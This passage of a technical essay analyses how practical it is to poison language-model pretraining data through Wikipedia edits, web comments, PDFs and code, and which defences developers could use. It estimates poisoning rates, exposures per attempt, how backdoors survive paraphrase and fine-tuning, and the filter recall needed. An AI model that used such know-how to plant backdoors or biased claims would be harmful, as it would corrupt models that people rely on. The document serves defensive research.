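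*Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023) estimates that an attacker could get an edit into the snapshot of English Wikipedia for 6.5% of articles. The researchers made no edits themselves. They collected 18 months of edits, up to June 2022, and used editors' comments to identify reversions and measure how long the reverted edits had lasted. About 32% of reversions came more than an hour after the edit. The 6.5% figure combines these times with an estimate of how accurately an attacker could predict when Wikipedia copies each article.

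Several assumptions make this figure conservative. It allows for only one attempt per article, and where the exact time that Wikipedia copied an article was unknown, it uses the time that was worse for the attacker. The data also came only from edits that somebody reverted, so a false statement that nobody noticed would last longer than the estimate allows.

Other assumptions favour the attacker. The team ignored blocks on offending users and limits on how fast one person can edit, and they chose the best timing with hindsight. They expect these restrictions would probably keep a real attacker below 6.5%.

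For an attacker who needs only a few hundred articles, the risk of being blocked by volunteers matters more than the 6.5% success rate. Olmo 3's Wikipedia collection, which includes Wikibooks, has 6.67 million documents, and 6.5% of them would be about 430,000. At that success rate, an attacker would have to make about 3,800 edits to poison 250 articles. The estimate doesn't account for the possibility that volunteers might notice the pattern and block the attacker long before that.

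Carlini and colleagues repeated the analysis for 35 other languages. The poisoning rates ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, and 22 of the 35 languages were easier to poison than English. Multilingual datasets also tend to rely more on Wikipedia than English datasets, so an attacker who targets a smaller language may find it easier to insert text and may have that text weighted more heavily. They again warn that blocks make the highest rates unlikely in practice.

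Researchers at Wikimedia, the foundation that runs Wikipedia, acknowledged the weakness before the paper came out. The estimate applies to the snapshots of that time, and any later change in how Wikimedia makes them would alter it.

Some dataset builders did respond to another attack in the same paper. Many image datasets contain only links, so an attacker who buys an expired web domain can change what people download from it. The maintainers of six such datasets now publish digital fingerprints of the original images so that downloaders can reject altered files. The check also rejects many files with harmless changes. In one dataset from 2018, 2.9 million of 3.3 million images were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched the originals.

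The snapshot that developers choose can also limit access. Ettinger and colleagues trained Olmo 3 on Wikipedia text collected no later than March 2023, more than two years before they released the model, so *p* was zero for any edit made after that date. But an old snapshot can also preserve a successful attack. Olmo 3 and its predecessor both used a collection of arXiv papers that ends in April 2023, so a poisoned paper in that collection could have reached both models.

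### Papers, code and question-and-answer sites

For the other favoured sources, Ettinger and colleagues describe what their filters remove but do not measure how easily an outsider could add text. Their figures therefore give only part of *p*.

They give the most detail on academic PDFs, a category that probably also includes some textbooks. Their crawler started from academic sites and paper repositories and gathered 238 million different files. Filters for language, spam, duplicates, personal information and formatting left 101 million, or 42%, in the final pool. By comparison, 15% of crawled web documents passed the first rule-based filters, before the team removed duplicates. None of the steps they describe for PDFs checks whether a paper's claims are true or who wrote it. To estimate *p*, we would still need the chance that the crawler finds a new PDF.

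Anyone can publish code on GitHub, but Olmo 3's team used a collection that other developers had already filtered for educational value. For the annealing phase, the team sampled from the top 20% of quality buckets in each programming language. This stricter selection makes it harder for an attacker to get code into the late phase, but it still depends on the code's educational value and not on who contributed it.

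Question-and-answer text goes through more steps. For the multiple-choice questions based on Reddit discussions, Ettinger and colleagues chose only academically relevant communities, then used about 27% of the rewritten tokens in the annealing phase. Each step lowers the chance that a particular post affects the model, but only the last step, the 27% sampling, has a published rate, so *p* is unknown here as well.

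*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a study in *Nature Medicine*, shows why curation does not guarantee accurate text. Alber, Yang and colleagues replaced some of the medical text in the Pile with false articles. TechSpot, a technology news site, reports that they chose 60 topics in general medicine, neurosurgery and medications, and that about 4.5% of the Pile's documents mentioned them. Even PubMed, a curated database of medical literature, contains misinformation, because some older papers describe tests and treatments that doctors have since abandoned. But these outdated papers do not show that an attacker could insert new false ones.

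According to the medical centre NYU Langone, whose researchers led the work, misinformation amounting to just 0.001% of the training data significantly raised the risk of medical harm from the models. TechSpot reports that at that level, more than 7% of the model's answers contained incorrect information, and that standard medical benchmarks did not reveal the problem.

The team calculated that a similar attack on the largest Llama 2 model, with 70 billion parameters, would need 40,000 articles, which would cost less than $100 to generate. That price does not include getting the articles into the training data. In the experiment, they altered the dataset directly, so *p* was effectively one.

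### Comments on ordinary web pages

Graf and colleagues, in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated *p* for comments that an outsider posts on other people's web pages. Their method, called HalfLife, multiplies the probabilities of three steps:

*p* = P(the page accepts comments) × P(text extraction keeps the comment) × P(the page passes the filters)

Each probability after the first applies only to pages that got through the previous step.

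The team looked for signs of a comment system in 181,857 pages from a late-2025 release of Common Crawl and found comments on 3.4% of them. They then replaced real comments with poisoned ones in their own copies of the pages. The poisoned comments averaged 37.5 words, and the tool that extracts plain text for Olmo 3 kept 71.9% of them.

Next, the team applied Olmo 3's filters. Of the pages with extracted comments, 28.8% passed the rule-based checks, 40.4% of those passed the English-language checks, and 47.1% of the remainder passed the quality classifier. Together, that is 5.5%. The result for the whole chain is

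0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013

or about 0.13%, although the paper's introduction gives 0.15%.

Whether a page passed the filters seems to have depended mostly on the page itself, not on the poison. With the original comments in place, 7.2% of the pages passed, which the team does not consider significantly different from the result with poisoned comments. The quality classifier scores whole documents, so a short comment can have little effect on a long page's score. The team also had a language model revise the poisoned comments over several rounds with feedback from the filters, but this did not significantly improve survival.

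Graf and colleagues note that 0.13% is about twice Wikipedia's share of the documents in Olmo 3's pool, which is 0.067%. The 0.13% figure measures how much of the web is exposed, and an attacker would have to comment on every suitable page to reach that many documents. The two figures are also not directly comparable, because 0.13% is a share of crawled pages before filtering and 0.067% is a share of documents after it. Filters discard most crawled pages, so the poisoned ones would make up a larger share of what remains.

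The estimate may also be too high because the 3.4% counts pages with any detected comment system, including those that require an account. In the team's breakdown by comment platform, about 23% of pages with comments (84,429 of 372,883) allow posting without one. If that proportion held throughout, the overall probability for anonymous comments would be about 0.03%. However, the breakdown comes from a different sample, and an attacker could create accounts. Moderators and spam filters would lower the probability further, but the team could not see those defences in the stored pages. They also tested only one set of filters, and commercial developers may use different crawlers.

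Adverts are another way to put text on other people's pages, but they failed completely in the same analysis, so an attacker could buy space on thousands of sites and get no exposures. Common Crawl stores pages as the server sends them, before any scripts run, and automatically placed adverts load only afterwards. The team found no text adverts in more than a million advertising slots on 330,567 pages. When they loaded 10,000 pages in a browser that runs scripts, most slots showed an advert, but usually in a separate frame that text extraction cannot read. The little text they could extract did not come from advertisers.

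### Poison in rewritten text

Graf and colleagues also tested how well four kinds of poison survive when developers have a language model rewrite web text before training. They inserted each kind into more than 250 documents that had already passed the filters, then asked GPT-4o mini to paraphrase every paragraph in the style of Wikipedia.

| Poison | What had to survive | Documents where it survived |
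|---|---|---|
| Gibberish after a trigger | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| Repeated instructions after a trigger | The repetition | 1.0% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Harmful answer after a trigger | The harmful answer | 70.0% |
| False or one-sided claim | The claim | 65.3% |

Paraphrasing almost completely removed the gibberish backdoor, the kind that needed only 250 documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments. Paraphrasing kept about two thirds of the claims, because a good paraphrase preserves meaning. Harmful answers mostly survived, but without the trigger they no longer form a backdoor. The model might still learn something harmful from them, though not the behaviour the attacker planned.

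These results probably don't apply exactly to text that developers turn into questions. A paraphrase keeps nearly everything in a paragraph, but a model that generates questions from a Wikipedia article could produce none about the poisoned sentence, or several. Olmo 3's Wikipedia questions filled 22.3 million documents, more than three times as many as the encyclopedia collection itself.

Rewriting therefore changes which attacks suit a favoured source. If developers train only on paraphrased text, *p* would fall almost to zero for a gibberish backdoor and by about a third for a false claim. If they also keep the original, as K2-V2's developers did with some web pages, the poison can still get in unchanged.

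### How much poisoned comments shift a model

To shift models' opinions, Graf and colleagues poisoned the training data with short questions and answers favouring one company over a rival, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models had 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters and trained on about 40 tokens of web text per parameter. They then fine-tuned each model on clean chat and safety data and tested how often it gave a higher probability to statements favouring the chosen company.

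The table shows the increase over a clean model of the same size, in percentage points. The last column gives the share of the effect that remained after fine-tuning when poison made up 0.1% of pretraining tokens.

| Model size | Before fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | Before fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.001% poison | After fine-tuning, 0.1% poison | Effect retained at 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
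| 65 million | 3.0 | 18.6 | 1.8 | 7.4 | 40% |
| 150 million | 4.7 | 20.1 | 3.1 | 5.6 | 28% |
| 260 million | 6.5 | 19.6 | 4.2 | 4.9 | 25% |
| 709 million | 11.1 | 20.7 | 1.5 | 0.9 | 4% |
| 1.3 billion | 11.2 | 19.0 | 2.3 | 2.6 | 14% |

Every poisoned base model shifted towards the attacker's choice, but fine-tuning removed most of the shift in the larger models. The two largest kept less than 15% of the effect at the highest poisoning rate. Their remaining shifts of one to three points could be noise, since the team used only 20 test pairs for each pair of companies. If the trend continues, this kind of poison would have little effect on a finished assistant of normal size. But the only post-training here was fine-tuning, and other attacks have lasted much better.

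The larger models trained on more text, so the results also help separate the effect of the amount of poison from the effect of its share. At 0.01% poison, the smallest model trained on about 260,000 poisoned tokens and shifted by 9.5 points. At 0.001%, the 709-million-parameter model trained on about 284,000 and shifted by 11.1 points. With ten times as much poison, the shifts were 18.6 and 17.6 points. Similar amounts had similar effects even though the shares differed by a factor of ten. This suggests that the near-constant-number result may extend to opinions, at least before fine-tuning, but the reading is tentative because model size and corpus size changed together.

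Each poisoned corpus drew on only 40 texts. If each text was roughly 50 tokens long, the smallest model would have trained on it about 13 times at the lowest rate and 1,300 times at the highest. The effect kept growing as the rate rose, so repeating a poison in pretraining can add to its influence, although these runs cannot measure the discount *r*.

Getting that much poison into a corpus through comments would be hard. For the largest model, 0.001% of the training data is about 520,000 tokens, or roughly 10,400 comments. If each attempt on a randomly chosen page has a 0.13% chance of succeeding, an attacker would need nearly eight million attempts.

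The short length of comments also weakens Graf and colleagues' comparison with the 250-document result. They calculate that an attacker would need to target between 100,000 and a million pages to get 250 poisoned documents into a corpus. But 250 comments of this length contain only about 12,500 tokens, compared with 420,000 in Souly and colleagues' successful runs. If the amount of poisoned text matters as well as the number of documents, 250 comments would probably be too few for the same backdoor.

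### Exposures per attempt

Published figures for Olmo 3's main training stage allow a rough comparison of sources. Web pages that pass the quality classifier average about 1.2 epochs if they hold 47.1% of the text in the web pool. The average for the whole pool, 0.55 epochs, would be too low for web comments because it includes rejected pages, which *p* already accounts for. The last column assumes that every exposure counts equally.

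| Attempt | *p* | *e* | Expected exposures per attempt | Attempts for 250 exposures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edit to the English Wikipedia | 6.5%, ignoring blocks | 0.68 | 0.044 | about 5,700 |
| Comment on a random crawled page | 0.13% | about 1.2 | 0.0016 | about 160,000 |
| Comment on a page that accepts comments | 4.0% | about 1.2 | 0.046 | about 5,400 |
| Academic PDF | at most 42% | 0.83 | at most 0.35 | at least 710 |
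| Code on GitHub | unknown | 3.0 | 3.0 × *p* | 84 ÷ *p* |

The two rows for comments use the same measurements and differ only in what counts as an attempt. In the first row, most attempts fail because the page has no comment section. An attacker who skips such pages succeeds almost 30 times as often per attempt, enough to match Wikipedia edits. Wikipedia's apparent advantage over the open web can therefore depend on how researchers define *p*.

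The value of a Wikipedia edit to an attacker also depends on the training recipe. With the 3.4 epochs that GPT-3's developers gave Wikipedia, an edit would yield 0.22 exposures, five times as many as in Olmo 3. An edit made after the March 2023 cut-off would be worth nothing to an attacker targeting Olmo 3.

Code has the highest weight in the table, but its rank by exposures per attempt can't be determined without *p*. A code file would give more exposures per attempt than a comment on a random page if *p* were above about 0.05%, and more than a Wikipedia edit if *p* were above about 1.5%. Olmo 3's published figures don't show whether *p* is above either value. The estimate for PDFs is also uncertain, because 42% is only the share of collected files that passed the filters and doesn't account for the chance that a file is collected. If the crawler found one new PDF in ten, the expected exposures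 would fall to 0.035 per attempt, below the value for a Wikipedia edit.

Some attempts also take more effort than others, and earlier attempts can affect later ones. Volunteers who catch one bad edit may check everything else from the same account, and a website that detects spam may block the sender. Dividing 250 by the expected exposures assumes that the thousandth attempt is as likely to succeed as the first. This is doubtful for both Wikipedia and comment sections, so the number of attempts needed is probably higher for each.

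Late training phases can change the ranking much more than these uncertainties could. In OLMo 2's late phase, the model trained on each Wikipedia article once but on the average web page only about 0.007 times. If only late exposures counted, a Wikipedia edit would yield 0.065 exposures on average. A comment on a page that accepts comments would yield about 0.0003, assuming that the filters for OLMo 2's web corpus let through the same share of comments. Wikipedia would then yield more than 200 times as many exposures per attempt, although the two were almost equal in Olmo 3's main stage.

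## Defences that follow from source weights and training schedules

A developer can protect a favoured source by making it harder to insert text into it, which lowers *p*, or by repeating its text less, which lowers *e*. Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker has to choose the poison first, and the developer can then inspect both the data and the trained model. Researchers have tested few of these defences against poison in pretraining, so most of the estimates here are calculations from published recipes.

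### Limits on repetition

If repeated copies have as much effect as new documents, 36 poisoned pages with seven copies each would supply 250 exposures. A cap of two copies per page raises the number of pages needed to 125, and a cap of one raises it to 250. The cap helps the developer less if repeats already have less effect than new documents.

A cap on repetition prevents small sources from filling their share of the mixture. Walsh and colleagues found that keeping the proportions of sources roughly constant worked best, so when they lengthened OLMo 2's late phase to 300 billion tokens, they used Wikipedia, Stack Exchange and the mathematics data four times each. With a cap of one copy in that phase, the 13-billion-parameter model would have trained on the average Wikipedia article about 2.3 times instead of 5.3. An attacker would then have needed about 110 poisoned articles instead of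 47, but Wikipedia would have supplied only a quarter of its intended tokens.

No published comparison appears to measure how such a cap affects benchmark scores. The closest evidence is the test by Ettinger and colleagues, in which a curve with up to seven copies of a page beat every flat filter, including one that used each page only 1.1 times. A strict cap would therefore probably hurt performance, although the test changed which pages were used as well as how often they were repeated. The loss may be small for some sources, since four copies did no better than two in OLMo 2's mathematics experiment.

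### Counting copies after mixing

*Dolma* (2024) describes a typical deduplication process for an open corpus. The developers first removed 53.2% of documents for having repeated web addresses, then 14.9% of the rest as exact copies or empty pages. They then removed 18.7% of paragraphs, mostly to get rid of standard text that recurs across pages.

Developers could count how many times each document and paragraph appears in the final mixture and compare that with the number set in the recipe. This would reveal, for example, pages that entered through two collections. Counting takes one pass through the data and needs no language model. Removing copies again after mixing would cancel the upweighting.

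Exact counts won't find poison that differs from one document to the next. In *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, Graf and colleagues added document-level deduplication to their simulated pipeline, and just as many poisoned comments survived, presumably because each was on a different page. Counting paragraphs could catch a comment posted word for word on thousands of pages, but not one reworded each time.

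### Waiting before accepting an edit

The estimate that an attacker could poison 6.5% of English Wikipedia articles assumes that the attacker can predict when Wikipedia copies each article into its monthly snapshot. If the time were unpredictable, a malicious edit would enter the snapshot only if it was online at that moment. An edit that volunteers revert after an hour would then be included about once in 720 attempts.

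A developer could also accept a revision only after it has stood unchanged for a set period, such as a week. This would block any edit that volunteers revert within the week, however well the attacker timed it. In the data behind the 6.5% estimate, volunteers made about two thirds of reversions within an hour, so even a short wait would stop most of those edits. Developers who use an old snapshot could check each article's later history and remove passages that editors have since reverted.

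A waiting period makes the text less current, and busy articles may rarely go a week without an edit. Developers already accept some delay, since Olmo 3 used Wikipedia text that was more than two years old. Neither taking snapshots at unpredictable times nor adding a waiting period helps against a false statement that nobody notices.

For ordinary web pages, Graf and colleagues suggest comparing copies of a page from different crawls and treating pages with new user comments as riskier. They also suggest removing comments during text extraction or filtering them separately from the rest of the page. Removing all comments would block this route almost completely, but it would discard discussions that developers value. For example, Olmo 3's quality classifier favours forum explanations, and Stack Exchange consists entirely of users' posts.

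Websites could also help by requiring accounts or limiting how fast people can post. WordPress runs 85.2% of the pages where the team found comments, so adopting these measures on that one platform could protect much of the web. Graf and colleagues did not test any of these measures.

### Hashes and provenance records

A content hash is a short fingerprint computed from a document, and almost any change to the document changes the hash. If developers record hashes when they collect text, they can detect later tampering. Storing a 32-byte hash for each of the 9.97 billion documents in Olmo 3's pool would take only about 320 gigabytes. But a hash can't show that a document was clean when the developer collected it.

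A provenance record would state where and when the developer found the document, its quality score, and the number of copies in each training stage. For synthetic text, it would also identify the original document. These records would make it easier for a developer who finds one poisoned document to find others from the same source, and any questions that a language model generated from them. They would not stop poisoning by themselves.

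Hu and colleagues recommend that developers prefer trusted sources and give anonymous web text less weight. This can backfire because giving a trusted source more weight also increases the number of exposures to any poison that gets into it. The change helps only if *p* falls by a larger factor than *e* rises. By rough estimates for Olmo 3's main stage, a Wikipedia edit and a comment on a web page gave an attacker nearly the same number of exposures per attempt, so shifting weight between them would gain little.

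### Screening in proportion to exposure

Close screening costs money for every token, so developers should spend more of it on documents that the model will see most often. For a document of length *L*, the number of poisoned exposures that screening prevents per token read is

P(poisoned) × *R* × *e* ÷ *L*

where *R* is the filter's recall, the share of poisoned documents that it catches. If two documents are equally long and equally suspicious, screening one with seven copies prevents seven times as many exposures as screening one with a single copy. With a repetition curve like Olmo 3's example, screening the top twentieth of a topic's pages could cover about a third of the exposures.

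Hu and colleagues argue that filters need near-perfect recall because so little poison is enough. How close to perfect depends on how many documents the attacker places. Suppose a backdoor fails if the model gets no more than 100 exposures, as in Souly and colleagues' experiments. If an attacker places *M* documents, the filter needs a recall of at least

*R* = 1 − 100 ÷ (*M* × *e*)

| Poisoned documents placed | Recall needed, one exposure each | Recall needed, seven exposures each |
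|---|---|---|
| 250 | 60% | 94.3% |
| 1,000 | 90% | 98.6% |
| 10,000 | 99% | 99.9% |

A mediocre filter could stop an attacker who places only 250 documents in a source that is not repeated during training, but it would fail against one who reaches a heavily repeated source or places many more documents than necessary. The calculation assumes that each document has the same chance of getting past the filter. In practice, a filter may catch every document in one style and none in another.

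False alarms are the other problem. Draganov and colleagues used a language model to look for suspicious themes in fine-tuning data, and it flagged 7.8% of the examples in a clean dataset. At that rate, it would flag 7.8 billion clean tokens in a 100-billion-token annealing mixture. Souly and colleagues' 250 documents contained 420,000 tokens, so even if it also flagged every poisoned token, only about one flagged token in 18,600 would be poison. People couldn't review that much text, so the developer would have to discard it all or accept the risk.

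### Inspecting the annealing mixture

The annealing mixture is often small enough for a developer to screen with a much more capable model than would be practical for the whole corpus. Ettinger and colleagues report that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model trained at 7,700 tokens per second on each GPU, and the 32-billion-parameter model at 1,960. Reading text takes roughly a third of the computation of training on it, because the model doesn't have to calculate changes to its weights. The table uses these figures to estimate the computation needed for one screening pass. Percentages are relative to the roughly 780,000 GPU-hours that the larger model's main pretraining stage would take at the reported speed.

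| Screening model | 100-billion-token annealing mixture | 5.5-trillion-token main mixture |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 1,200 GPU-hours (0.15%) | 66,000 GPU-hours (8.5%) |
| 32 billion parameters | 4,700 GPU-hours (0.6%) | 260,000 GPU-hours (33%) |

For the price of screening the main mixture once, the developer could screen the annealing mixture 55 times, using different models or looking for different kinds of poison. These estimates cover only the cost of reading the documents. Having the model write out its reasoning about each document would cost more, while screening repeated documents only once would save some money.

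Even the smaller mixture is far too large for people to read in full. At 250 words a minute, 100 billion tokens would take one person about 2,500 working years. But people can check the list of sources and read samples from each.

The advantage shrinks as late phases grow. Nemotron 3 Ultra's second phase has 5 trillion tokens, so one pass with the smaller screening model would take about 60,000 GPU-hours. Developers who use synthetic text may also need to screen the original documents as well as the rewritten versions.

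### Rerunning the phase without a suspect source

If a developer saves a checkpoint before annealing and later suspects one of the sources, it can remove that source and repeat only the last phase. At the reported training speed, training the larger Olmo 3 model on 100 billion tokens takes about 14,200 GPU-hours. On a thousand GPUs, that is about 14 hours, compared with more than a month for the main stage.

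The developer would also have to repeat everything that came after the phase, which can cost much more.

| Stage of Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | Approximate GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Main pretraining stage | 780,000 |
| Annealing phase | 14,200 |
| Extra stage on longer documents, 100 billion tokens | 14,200 or more |
| One supervised fine-tuning run | 9,200 |
| Extended reinforcement learning run | 113,000 |

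The last four rows add up to about 150,000 GPU-hours, or a fifth of the main stage, excluding preference training and an earlier reinforcement learning run of about five days. Removing a suspect source therefore takes the least compute before post-training begins, which is a reason to screen the annealing mixture and test the model at that point.

Repeating the annealing phase is not technically difficult, and Walsh and colleagues did so for each OLMo 2 model. An exact repeat requires the checkpoint, the optimiser's saved state and the order of the data. The Pythia developers published all three, so Souly and colleagues could resume training for their experiments.

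But rerunning the late phase can't remove what the model learned earlier. If an attacker had poisoned 250 of the Wikipedia articles used for OLMo 2's 7-billion-parameter model, removing Wikipedia from the late phase would still leave 250 exposures from the main stage. If the attacker had instead poisoned 250 Stack Exchange posts, removing that source would eliminate all the known exposures, because the developers added it only in the late phase. Training on clean data in the new run might weaken the earlier poison's effect, but Souly and colleagues found that this happens slowly.

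Developers could reduce the risk by training on their least trusted sources early and using only carefully screened text at the end. In the *Hubble* experiments, the finished model showed no memorisation of texts it had seen only in the first quarter of training. Nobody appears to have tested whether a backdoor would fade in the same way.

### Poison that filters miss

Simple filters can catch simple poisoning attacks. A word-frequency check and a language model each caught every example of a standard backdoor that Draganov and colleagues used as a control. Keyword filters do worse when the trigger and the behaviour look ordinary. *Interactive Backdoor Attacks in LLM-Based Proactive Dialogue Systems* (2026) reports that keyword screening of fine-tuning dialogues removed none of the poisoned examples, in sets of 100 to 500.

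Poison written as plain prose, like Hu and colleagues' most effective documents, gives a filter even less to search for. With the natural trigger, those documents contained no rare string. Graf and colleagues removed the chat labels, which a filter could easily have spotted, from their poisoned comments. The largest base model still shifted by 18.2 percentage points, compared with 19.0 with the labels, but after fine-tuning, the unlabelled version had no measurable effect on that model.

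In indirect poisoning, the training data never contains the behaviour the attacker wants the model to learn. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2026) taught models a secret response to a secret prompt, although neither appeared in the corpus. They calculated how training on the secret pair would change a model's weights, then searched for other texts that would push the weights in a similar direction. Poisoning less than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough. They present the method mainly as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone trained on their data.

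A filter that looks for the trigger next to the behaviour would find nothing in indirectly poisoned data, so searching for a known behaviour is not enough. But the poisoned texts were mostly incoherent. In the 2025 version of the paper, Bouaziz and colleagues ran an Nvidia quality classifier on them, and it rated every one as low quality. A recipe like Olmo 3's, which discards the lowest-scoring pages, might therefore remove such poison without looking for it. The paper also used a generous measure of success, counting a response token if it was among the model's 20 most likely predictions. Indirect poisoning has not yet produced a practical attack on a well-filtered corpus.

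Draganov and colleagues' poison is harder to remove. They instructed a model to favour a person, country or religion, collected short, ordinary answers from it, and filtered out all obvious references to the favoured subject. Every example in the dataset was poisoned, but a language model with a full description of the attack flagged at most 5.8% of them. Rewriting every answer cut the attack's success rate in GPT-4.1 Mini from 78% to 24% for Ronald Reagan but raised it from 36% to 52% for the United Kingdom.

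However, this attack depends on the poisoned share of the data, so a few hundred such examples would probably do little in an annealing phase. The gibberish backdoor needs only 250 documents, but they look strange. Hu and colleagues' attack used plain prose but worked well only with about half a million documents. None of these attacks combines a small number of documents, ordinary-looking text and reliable survival through post-training, but defenders can't assume that nobody will find one that does.

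Developers therefore also need defences that don't depend on finding the poison. Draganov and colleagues recommend auditing the finished model. When they questioned models directly about their preferences, a judge noticed something odd in every test of the standard attack, compared with 30% of tests on a clean model. The same questions were much less effective when the preference appeared only with a trigger.

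Hu and colleagues consider it more practical to check an agent's actions before they run. Whatever the trigger is, their backdoor does harm only if the agent executes a command. A developer can run the agent in an isolated environment with few permissions, or require a person's approval for risky operations. These measures protect against poison from any source or stage of training, but they make agents slower and less independent. They also offer little protection against a model that only gives biased answers.
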